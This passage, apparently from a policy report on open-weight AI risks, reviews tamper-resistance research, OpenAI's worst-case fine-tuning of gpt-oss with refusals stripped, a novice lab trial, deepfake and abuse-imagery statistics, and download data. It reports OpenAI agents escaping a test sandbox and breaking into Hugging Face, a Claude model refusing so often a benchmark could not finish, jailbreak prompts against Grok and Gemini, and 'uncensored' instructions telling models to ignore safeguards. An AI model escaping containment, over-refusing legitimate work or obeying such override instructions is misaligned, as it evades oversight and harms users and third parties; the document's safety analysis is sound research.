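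There is much less evidence that the protection would survive an attack than there is for *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the removed subjects with about half a million tokens of further training, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can carry out tasks, and did not check whether later training as a chatbot would weaken the separation. A simpler existing technique, which attaches small adapters to a model trained only on general text, did about as well in several tests but worse with combinations of subjects. The team accepts that no method might be able to cleanly separate a dangerous skill from a useful one that overlaps heavily with it.

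If the method works at larger scales, a developer could publish the weights without the dangerous modules and offer the complete model to verified users on its own servers. That would resemble Anthropic's arrangement for Fable and Mythos, except that the public could download the restricted version. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. The developer would have to delete the modules from the published file rather than disable them, because users could switch disabled modules back on.

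### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI prepared for its 2025 open-weight release by assuming that somebody would defeat the safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack by a skilled group that had millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build such a model itself. They removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

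OpenAI was testing for a "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats. The team used o3 as a baseline because OpenAI had already placed that closed model below "High". To judge marginal risk, they also compared the altered gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models that anyone could already download.

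| Tests | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four tests used by OpenAI | One point ahead on one, behind on three | Usually ahead, sometimes within the margin of error |
| Biology, four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About level on average | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Behind | Not compared |
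| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed every one unless given hints | Not compared |

The extra training helped in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it got better at using the web. The model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The gains in hacking were within the margin of error. The model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as misjudging how long a command would take or giving up too early, and more practice at hacking did not fix these problems.

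Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, without significantly advancing the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights. It also considered other factors, including possible routes to harm and the available safeguards.

Some flaws in the comparison made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. The team did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so it underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. Other flaws made gpt-oss look less dangerous. The tools around the model were basic and the training examples limited, so a patient attacker might have got more out of it. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that gpt-oss greatly increased the danger in August 2025, but it is much weaker as an estimate of what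 the most capable attackers could do with the model.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object to comparing each release with existing models, because the baseline keeps changing and OpenAI set the terms without external oversight. METR and others commented on the methods, but none could have stopped the release. Wallace and colleagues partly agree, since they too warn that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases.

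The study also cast some doubt on data filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. Casper and colleagues count this as a case where filtering was ineffective. It doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, though, because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the whole subject, while a model trained on half as many biology papers is still trained on a great many.

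### Whether other developers have repeated it

In the audit by Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss was the only model whose developer had reported tests designed for open weights. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. RAND's later audit suggests that such tests remained rare until at least April 2026.

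In a recent case, Axios reported that Z.ai planned to use GLM-5.3's two-week delay to test and strengthen the model's safety and security controls. A developer could test such controls thoroughly and still learn little about what the model can do once they are removed. OpenAI's study still has no clear successor on the public record.

SaferAI, a nonprofit, partly filled the gap by testing the previous model, GLM-5.2, on offensive hacking and on biology tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind the leading closed models in these fields. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

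SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 largely as a casual user would encounter it. The lack of refusals matters less for a determined attacker with the weights, whom refusals would not have stopped, than for someone who would have given up at the first one. CAISI separately described the model's safeguards as mixed and found that they allow it to help develop working attacks on software.

Refusing everything also hinders defenders, as Hugging Face found when hosted models would not help it repel an attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems capable of stopping one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and hospitals can't adapt that quickly. They may both be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face employs people who can start using a new model in an afternoon and most hospitals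 do not.

Closed models also have weak safeguards. The Next Web reports that another nonprofit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of prompts that get past the refusals of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro across many kinds of request. xAI and Google can fix the version everybody uses, but Z.ai can fix only the copy it hosts.

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether a model can help someone at a laboratory bench. High scores on biology questions do not prove that it can. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions each.

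The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to choose, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The models ran without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests, which makes the trial relevant to open-weight models, although all the models tested were closed.

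Three of the five tasks, the core of the trial, were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a laboratory virus that carries a gene for a green fluorescent protein. Together they resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Success on all core tasks, as assumed in planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Success on all core tasks, as experts and forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
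| Actual success on all core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Actual success at keeping cells alive | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core tasks was not statistically significant. The group with AI succeeded 0.79 times as often as the group without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices would succeed without AI, the figure with AI could plausibly be anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. Only nine people completed the core tasks, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

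The trial was too small because the team had planned for success rates several times higher than those it saw. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of "no significant difference" makes a very large benefit from AI unlikely, but it doesn't show that AI was useless.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI grew cells successfully about six days earlier than those without it, and more of them reached each of 21 intermediate steps, out of the 22 that the team tracked. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI would raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

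The transcripts help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and novices could not easily tell. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because copying a hand movement is easier than following a description of one. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

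A trained biologist might have caught those mistakes and asked better questions. But trained biologists also need less help, so AI could help them either more or less than it helps novices, and this trial cannot show which. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it split the work into separate, sometimes simplified tasks. Someone acting alone would face the obstacles that the trial removed, but might also have more than eight weeks.

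The age of the models also limits the findings. Participants began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in the later part of the trial. By July 2026, CAISI had rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released months after the trial ended, so anyone can now download a model that is probably more capable overall than those the participants used. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

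The trial is more informative about gpt-oss. OpenAI's altered version did about as well as o3 in biology, and o3 was among the models that gave the trial's novices little measurable help. The two studies used different methods and neither is conclusive, but together they make it less likely that the 2025 release gave many beginners a dangerous new ability.

### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 technical problems, in five areas, that researchers would need to solve to manage the risks of open-weight models well.

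| Area | What researchers still need to learn |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering prevents; how to extend it to more languages, images and larger models; when a model can work out dangerous skills from harmless text |
| Training against tampering | How to remove knowledge for good; how to replace it with false beliefs; how to stop a model using harmful information that a user supplies |
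| Tests of altered models | How to build common benchmarks; which alterations a worst-case test should include; which attacks reveal most for their cost; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | How to protect the hidden part of a model that is split between user and developer; how to make split models fast enough; whether hardware locks or encryption can be practical |
| Tracing copies | How to make watermarks that survive ordinary changes; how to work out which models descend from which; how to prove how a developer trained a model |

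Filtering training data already works in small models, and the main uncertainty is how far it extends. Teaching a model false beliefs is much further from working. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on false biology, hoping to mislead anyone who tried to extract accurate information. This added no convincing protection to filtering, and it often improved the filtered models' scores on questions about hazardous knowledge.

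In a split release, part of the model runs on the user's computer and the rest stays on the developer's server. The developer can then cut off a fraudster while still letting a laboratory study some of the weights. But the two parts have to exchange data constantly, which slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the part on the server. Encrypting the whole model instead is practical only for models with up to tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a leading language model has.

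Casper and colleagues do not expect any safeguard to withstand unlimited retraining, so they aim to make harmful changes difficult enough to deter people. Private developers have little reason to pay for this, since the work is risky and customers seldom ask for it. A company that did filter its data carefully would also struggle to prove it. Cryptographic proofs could in principle confirm that a developer left certain text out of training, but producing them for a large model currently takes far too much computing power, so buyers have to trust the developer's claims.

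## Records of harm from models in circulation

The best-documented harm from open-weight models comes from image generators. People have adapted them to make sexual pictures of real women and children, and some of this happens on public websites where researchers can count it. There is much less evidence of harm from language models, since researchers can rarely tell which model wrote a scam email.

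### Image generators adapted to real people

A deepfake is a realistic fake image of an identifiable person. Anyone with an image generator's weights can fine-tune it on photographs of somebody so that it reproduces their face and body. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small extra set to load beside them. This can require as few as 20 photographs and take as little as 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The resulting file is small and easy to share, and people can use each copy to make any number of images.

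*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted models made to depict real people on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators. Creators there can tag a model "Celebrity", and nearly all models with this tag were made to produce lifelike pictures of real people. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of them, with 14.9 million downloads since the site opened in November 2022. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released the weights of Flux, a better image generator, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Not everyone depicted was famous. More than 1,000 of the models had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers.

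The team also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Flux and Stable Diffusion on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged just over 2,000 to be deepfake models, and 96% of those depicted women. None of the descriptions they examined mentioned consent from the person depicted.

A download might lead to thousands of images or none, so these figures are a poor guide to the number of images or victims. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images and had to infer sexual purposes from the labels. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy" but only 0.2% had "nude". The second figure is probably too low, because Civitai bans sexual images of real people, which gives creators a reason to avoid explicit tags. The study also missed every model that people shared privately. It is good evidence that deepfake generators were popular and easy to get, but it doesn't show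 how often people used them for sexual images.

### Images of child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has legal permission to view and assess images of child sexual abuse. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) points out that the new count covers only still images. It is therefore not comparable with the IWF's better-known total of 8,029 for 2025, which includes videos.

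The growth rate depends heavily on what the IWF counts. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports containing such material. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts images and videos together, and its *Harm without limits* (2026) also counts videos separately. The table's approximate 2024 figures are calculated from the 14% rise.

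| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| Images and videos together | About 7,000 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | Up 26,385% |
| Still images | About 7,000 | About 4,500 | Down about 35% |

The percentage increase for videos is so large mostly because there were few in 2024. Still images apparently became less common in 2025 while videos rose sharply, so the 40% rise in still images in 2026 is measured against a low year. Even so, the IWF found nearly as many still images in six months of 2026 as in all of 2024.

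All these numbers also depend on what the public reports and where analysts look. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* cautions that some creators make large sets of images of the same child, so the totals do not count separate children. Reports from children are closer to a count of people harmed. Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken offline, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* adds that ordinary photo editing may have produced some of these images.

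These totals don't separate open-weight models from closed ones. The evidence that open models matter here comes from offenders' discussions. The IWF calls such models "the tool of choice" for offenders because they run offline and nobody moderates what users ask for. Some dark-web forums ban members who try to use cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, for fear that the company could identify them. In December 2025, analysts found 202 adapted models on one forum, some trained to depict known victims of abuse.

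This is strong evidence about those forums, but their members are unusually careful to stay anonymous. A teenager who uses a "nudify" app on a photo of a classmate may not know what kind of model it runs. Hosted services can also cause such harm when their safeguards are weak. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind sexual deepfakes, cites a news report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over such deepfakes.

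### Language models on exposed computers

Ollama is a free program that lets people run open-weight language models on their own computers. By default, only that computer can reach the model, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. For *Silent Brothers*, researchers at the security company SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a firm that scans the internet, to search for machines exposed this way.

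Scans over 293 days found 175,108 publicly accessible machines running Ollama in 130 countries. Many were online only briefly, and 36% appeared in the scans just once. A core of about 23,000 produced roughly three-quarters of the observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 21,100 machines on a single day in September 2025. This single-day count is a better guide to how many machines a stranger could use at any one time.

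Almost half of the 175,108 machines advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software. A stranger who reached one of these machines might be able to read its owner's files as well as generate text. The most common models were from the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, and Kimi K3 is at least 200 times larger than that.

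The researchers also found 201 machines, about one in 870, with standard "uncensored" instructions that tell the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number is higher, because they could see only the instructions that a machine revealed when queried. Such instructions are weak evidence of crime, since a novelist or a security tester might also want them.

SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use exposed machines to write spam or phishing messages while the owners pay for the electricity. The scan counted exposed machines but did not measure how often anyone misused them this way. It also could not find criminals who run models on private machines, as competent criminals have strong reason to do. The number of exposed machines is therefore a better indicator of how many owners are careless than of how many people misuse open-weight models.

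### Confirmed attacks and predictions

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found phishing emails aimed at government bodies. The attachment was disguised as a ministry document but contained malware called LAMEHUG. According to Security Affairs' *LameHug*, CERT-UA linked the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian hacking group.

The malware LAMEHUG sent written requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the commands it returned. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods, records that the attackers used these commands to collect documents and information about the infected computers. This is a confirmed use of an open-weight model in a real attack, but the malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's hosted service, so the attackers gave up the privacy of running the model themselves. The commands were also single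 lines that a competent hacker could have written in advance, so the attack might have gone much the same way without a language model.

Some recorded attacks with closed models relied on AI much more heavily. A state-sponsored group built Anthropic's Claude into an automated hacking system and used it against 30 targets, according to OSS Malta's *AI-Fueled Cyberattack*, which summarises a report by Anthropic. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes another attacker, apparently with little skill, who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The attacker often gave Claude only vague instructions, and Claude found exposed services, wrote the attack code and collected the data.

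Closed models have also caused harm without a criminal directing them. The security company F5 explains that the OpenAI agents Hugging Face fought off were being tested on their hacking skills. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their isolated environment, then broke into Hugging Face.

Lawfare argues that the low-skilled attacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on a private computer. This is plausible, given how quickly open-weight models have caught up in hacking, but it is a prediction about a different model. Evidence about GLM-5.2 is also indirect. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security reports in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its refusals. That shows interest in the model, and perhaps experiments with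 it, but does not identify a victim. Transmit Security, which sells fraud protection, rates how likely criminals are to choose various open-weight models, but says that its ratings are forecasts and that it has not seen every model used in a criminal campaign.

Fraud is even harder than hacking to trace to a model. The fake insurance letters from the earlier example would look much the same whether the fraudster used a closed model, an open-weight one or no model.

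### Why incident counts mislead

Anthropic could investigate the campaign against 30 targets because the attackers' requests went through its service. If the group had run an open-weight model privately, no company would have had those requests to examine. The victims might have discovered the break-ins without learning that AI was involved.

A longer list of incidents involving closed models does not show whether they are more or less dangerous than open-weight models, because nobody knows what share of misuse is detected for either. Suppose criminals misuse a closed model 1,000 times in a year and private copies of an open-weight model 5,000 times. If the closed model's host detects and publishes 10% of the cases on its service, and investigators trace 1% of the others, the public record would show 100 incidents for the closed model and 50 for the open-weight one, even though criminals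 misused the open-weight model five times as often.

Hosts also decide how hard to look for misuse and how much to publish. A company that investigates thoroughly and reports what it finds will seem to have a worse problem than one that does neither.

With deepfakes, the bias can make closed models look less harmful. Hawkins and colleagues could measure demand because Civitai publishes download counts, but outsiders have no equivalent count of the sexual images people have requested from Grok. Comparing 14.9 million downloads with a few news stories about a hosted service would therefore be as misleading as comparing published hacking incidents.

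Investigators can sometimes identify the model used in an incident. LAMEHUG sent its requests to a named model, and image files may contain data about the generator and adaptations used to make them, though the IWF notes that offenders can remove this data. Estimating marginal risk requires knowing how many attackers could have done the same thing with other tools, which even a complete list of incidents would not show.

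Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there had not yet been widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The warning makes most sense for harms that are easy to miss, such as fraud. An attack that killed thousands of people would be obvious even if nobody could identify the model used, so the absence of one is some evidence that the models available then were safe in that respect. It is much weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, whose weights became public only around the start of September 2026.

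### What platforms can remove

Hugging Face prohibits content published without the consent of the people it represents, but Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 deepfake models there. Civitai's rules leave a larger gap because their ban on showing real people in a sexual context applies mainly to the pictures on the site. A model that can produce sexual images of an actress may stay up if the pictures advertising it are not sexual.

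Platforms can enforce stricter rules. Civitai forbids lifelike depictions of children, and the researchers found no models there designed to make them. The company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse imagery and removing about five to ten models a month. It could also reduce the supply of adult deepfakes by banning a few prolific creators, since one account had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models. But about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one, so these bans would not stop everyone. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that platforms could require evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person.

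After a platform removes an adapted model, people who already have the file can keep using it if they also have the image generator it adapts. The IWF finds these files especially hard to eliminate because they are small, work offline and pass easily between private users, sometimes over encrypted networks that it cannot monitor. Removing a model also does not remove the pictures people have already made with it.

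Language models present a similar problem. Hugging Face can refuse requests from a program like LAMEHUG, but the attackers could download Qwen and run it elsewhere. A cloud company can shut down an exposed machine it hosts, but SentinelLABS found that this is much harder with machines on home connections. It also could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the machines it scanned, depending on the method.

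## Download and usage records

Sites that host models also count downloads, so researchers can study ordinary use of shared models as well as misuse. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users on its platform in 2025. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that roughly one in six people worldwide uses generative AI, so only a small minority of these people can be developing models on Hugging Face, whether by training them, adapting them or converting them for other hardware.

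### Five years of Hugging Face downloads

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed weekly downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Several of the researchers work for Hugging Face, which supplied its internal logs. The team counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

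Some software downloads the same old model every time it runs a test. vLLM, a program for running language models, does this with OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses. Most of the study's comparisons therefore include only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. This excludes a lot of automated traffic, but also real use of older models.

| Where the developer is | Share of downloads, whole period | Share, models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
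|---|---|---|
| Individuals with no affiliation | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| India | 0.9% | 3.4% |

Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Then Stable Diffusion came out and thousands of hobbyists began adapting it. Developers outside the top 20 went from 20% of downloads to more than half. Longpre and colleagues measured concentration partly with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of market shares, so ten equal developers would score 0.1 and a monopolist 1. The index fell steeply as hobbyists joined, but it rose again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen took 14% of the downloads of recent models.

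China's lead over the United States in these figures is only 1.3 percentage points, while developers with no assigned country account for 57.6% of recent downloads. The largest single account, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%. It converts other developers' models to run on personal computers, so downloads of its copy of a Qwen model count as international rather than Chinese. In some analyses, the team credited these downloads to the original developer instead.

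The figures also group downloads by the developer's country, so a clinic in Kenya that downloads Qwen adds to China's share. They don't show where the people who download the models live.

### Downloads in 2026

Later counts put Chinese models much further ahead, but they use such different methods that they do not form a trend.

| Count | What it covers | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | All kinds of models created in the year to August 2025 | 17.1% |
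| Hugging Face | Downloads "in the past year", as of March 2026 | 41% |
| Praas and colleagues | 2025 downloads of recent models | Over 45% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) left out image generators and most models uploaded by individuals, which removes many of the downloads that have no country in the table by Longpre and colleagues. It found that Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. Qwen alone had 942 million, nearly twice as many as Llama. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used a public dashboard, which Longpre and colleagues say has less precise data than the internal logs. Hugging Face did not explain how it calculated its figure of 41%.

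Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, though it has an interest in a high count. According to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*, Hugging Face had counted 2.05 billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models so far in 2026. Alibaba runs its own download site, ModelScope, which might explain some of the difference. Qwen leads on either figure, since Hugging Face counted 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta.

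Hugging Face counts almost any request for a model's files as a download in its public totals, so they don't measure how many people use a model. A cloud company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers, and an automated test can download one every hour without anyone using it. Kimi K2.5, one of the largest open-weight models, had 11.7 million downloads by May 2026, but there cannot be nearly that many computers able to run it. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August report, a small model used for searching text had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. No model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded.

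Downloads are most useful for comparing models of similar size and age. Lambert and Brand compare each model with the tenth most downloaded model of its size at the same number of days after release. After 180 days, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model, so an American model can still be among the most downloaded of its size even though Qwen leads overall.

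Hugging Face wrote in March that the top 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of downloads, and the Open Source Initiative repeated the figure. This is probably a mistake, because Longpre and colleagues report the same 49.6% for 2,875 models that were in the top 200 in at least one week. Downloads are still very concentrated, but among more models than Hugging Face stated.

### Traffic through OpenRouter

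Hosted services can measure use more directly than download counters. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of over 100 trillion tokens handled by OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests to more than 300 models. The researchers could see which model each customer chose and how much text it processed, but not the text itself. They work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

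Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025. Over the whole year, Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0% of weekly tokens and other open-weight models 13.7%. The Chinese share rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. RedMonk cites a later report in which Chinese models' share of business customers' tokens on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% by mid-2026.

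In the study by Aubakirova and colleagues, DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens and Qwen's processed 5.6 trillion, yet Qwen is far ahead in downloads. This seems to be because people download Qwen's small models to run or adapt themselves, but use DeepSeek's large ones through a hosting service. Lambert and Brand's figures support this, with Qwen accounting for 44% of downloads of models under 10 billion weights and DeepSeek for 47% of downloads of models above 250 billion.

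OpenRouter's customers are a poor sample of AI users. They want to switch between models, and the data leave out people who use ChatGPT or DeepSeek's own app. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter data because its user base is limited and the figures favour models that are hard to get elsewhere. OpenRouter also has no record of models that people run on their own machines, an objection made in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog. The Open Source Initiative quotes a lower estimate from Mozilla, which puts open models at 20% of tokens.

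Lambert and Brand show Meta's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter falling from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. They had figures only for each month's ten most used open models, so the zero may mean only that Llama dropped out of the top ten.

### Use in science and public code

Scientific papers usually name the models used in the research, so they provide a record that does not depend on any one platform. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million papers and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 whose research used a language model. Software separated actual use from passing mentions, and its classifications matched the test labels 89% of the time.

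Papers that compare many models tend to include open-weight ones by default, and 87% did in 2026. Dunivin therefore looked mainly at papers that used a single model family, where the choice better reflects researchers' preferences. The share of these papers using OpenAI's GPT family fell from 81% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, while the share using open-weight families reached 44%, half of which was Qwen.

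| Single-family papers in 2026, adjusted estimates | With a Chinese institution | With no observed link to China |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight models | 37.1% | 9.2% |
| Other open-weight models | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| All open-weight models | 52.1% | 27.7% |

Dunivin concludes that this is not a general turn towards open science, since much of the growth comes from researchers in China choosing Chinese models. That seems right, though more than a quarter of the papers with no link to China also used open-weight models. The papers do not always show whether the researchers kept a copy of the weights or paid a host to run the model, so it is unclear how many could repeat their work on the same model.

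Counts of public code mostly measure development. The Open Source Initiative, citing Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index* report, gives a total of over 5 million AI-related projects on GitHub in late 2025, up from 1 million in 2020. Özcan and colleagues cite GitHub's narrower count of nearly 150,000 generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as in 2023, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. A project can be an abandoned student exercise or a few lines of code that send requests to a closed model. These totals show that many more people are trying to build with AI, but not how many of them rely on open weights.

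### Lower-income countries and smaller languages

Microsoft estimates the share of each country's working-age population that uses generative AI. *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft starts from anonymous data on its own products and adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population. The estimates cover 147 economies but do not distinguish between open-weight and closed models.

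| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 |

The latest column comes from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). Microsoft describes the divide as widening and says that adoption grew almost twice as fast in the North during 2025. This is true in percentage points, but adoption grew by about 8% relative to its starting level in both regions. The ratio between them barely changed until early 2026, when the North's lead increased slightly.

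The averages also cover countries with very different rates of use. In the first quarter of 2026, 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI, compared with 31.3% in the United States. South Africa had the highest rate in Africa at 23.1%, while Nigeria's was 10.1%, according to iAfrica.

Misra and colleagues find that AI use rises with national income, but that people in poorer countries who have internet access use it a good deal. This suggests that many more people there would use AI if they could get online. Free model downloads don't help people who lack the electricity, internet connection or computing needed for AI, a group that Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates at nearly four billion.

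Language is a separate obstacle. The same report finds lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little text for training, even after adjusting for income and internet access. South Korea's experience suggests that models that work better in the local language can increase use. OpenAI's best free model scored 16 on the Korean university entrance test in the GPT-3.5 era, while GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. The share of Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% to 30.7% during 2025, the largest increase of any country. But the government was also promoting AI, and a craze for cartoon-style pictures attracted many new users. All three models were closed, so a country can gain a lot from AI in its own language without access to any weights.

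DeepSeek is the best evidence that an open-weight developer can reach people whom American companies do not. Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and its use in Africa at two to four times that in other regions. American services are often restricted or expensive in these places. But DeepSeek also offers a free chatbot that requires no credit card, and Huawei has promoted it in Africa. Microsoft's figures cannot show how much of DeepSeek's reach is due to its open weights rather than the free app, which is probably how most people there use it.

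### Who can run Kimi K3

One way to test whether downloadable weights give everyone access is to calculate how much memory a model needs. For a model such as Llama 3.1 405B, the minimum is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Quantisation, which compresses weights from the usual two bytes to one byte or half a byte, saves memory but can make answers worse.

| | Two bytes per weight | One byte | Half a byte |
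|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |
| H100 chips needed, at 80 GB each | 70 | 35 | 18 |
| Small model, 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |

These are minimum figures, because the computer also needs memory for the text it is working on. Chips usually come in servers of eight, so even the most compressed version of K3 would need three servers, or 24 chips. At the early 2025 price of $25,000 per chip, the chips alone would cost $600,000. The one-byte version would need five servers, with $1 million of chips.

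Some very large models use only part of their weights for each token. Kimi K2, for instance, uses 32 billion of its trillion. This greatly reduces the computation needed but not the memory, since the next token may require any of the other weights. Volunteers have made compressed versions of models as large as K3 for llama.cpp, a program that can also use a computer's ordinary memory. An enthusiast with an unusually large server could run one this way, though slowly.

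A laptop with 16 GB of memory can hold the 8-billion-weight model at half a byte per weight, with plenty left for other programs. A student could use it on a train without an internet connection, and a small clinic could summarise notes without sending them anywhere. The model would make more mistakes than K3 and contain much less knowledge.

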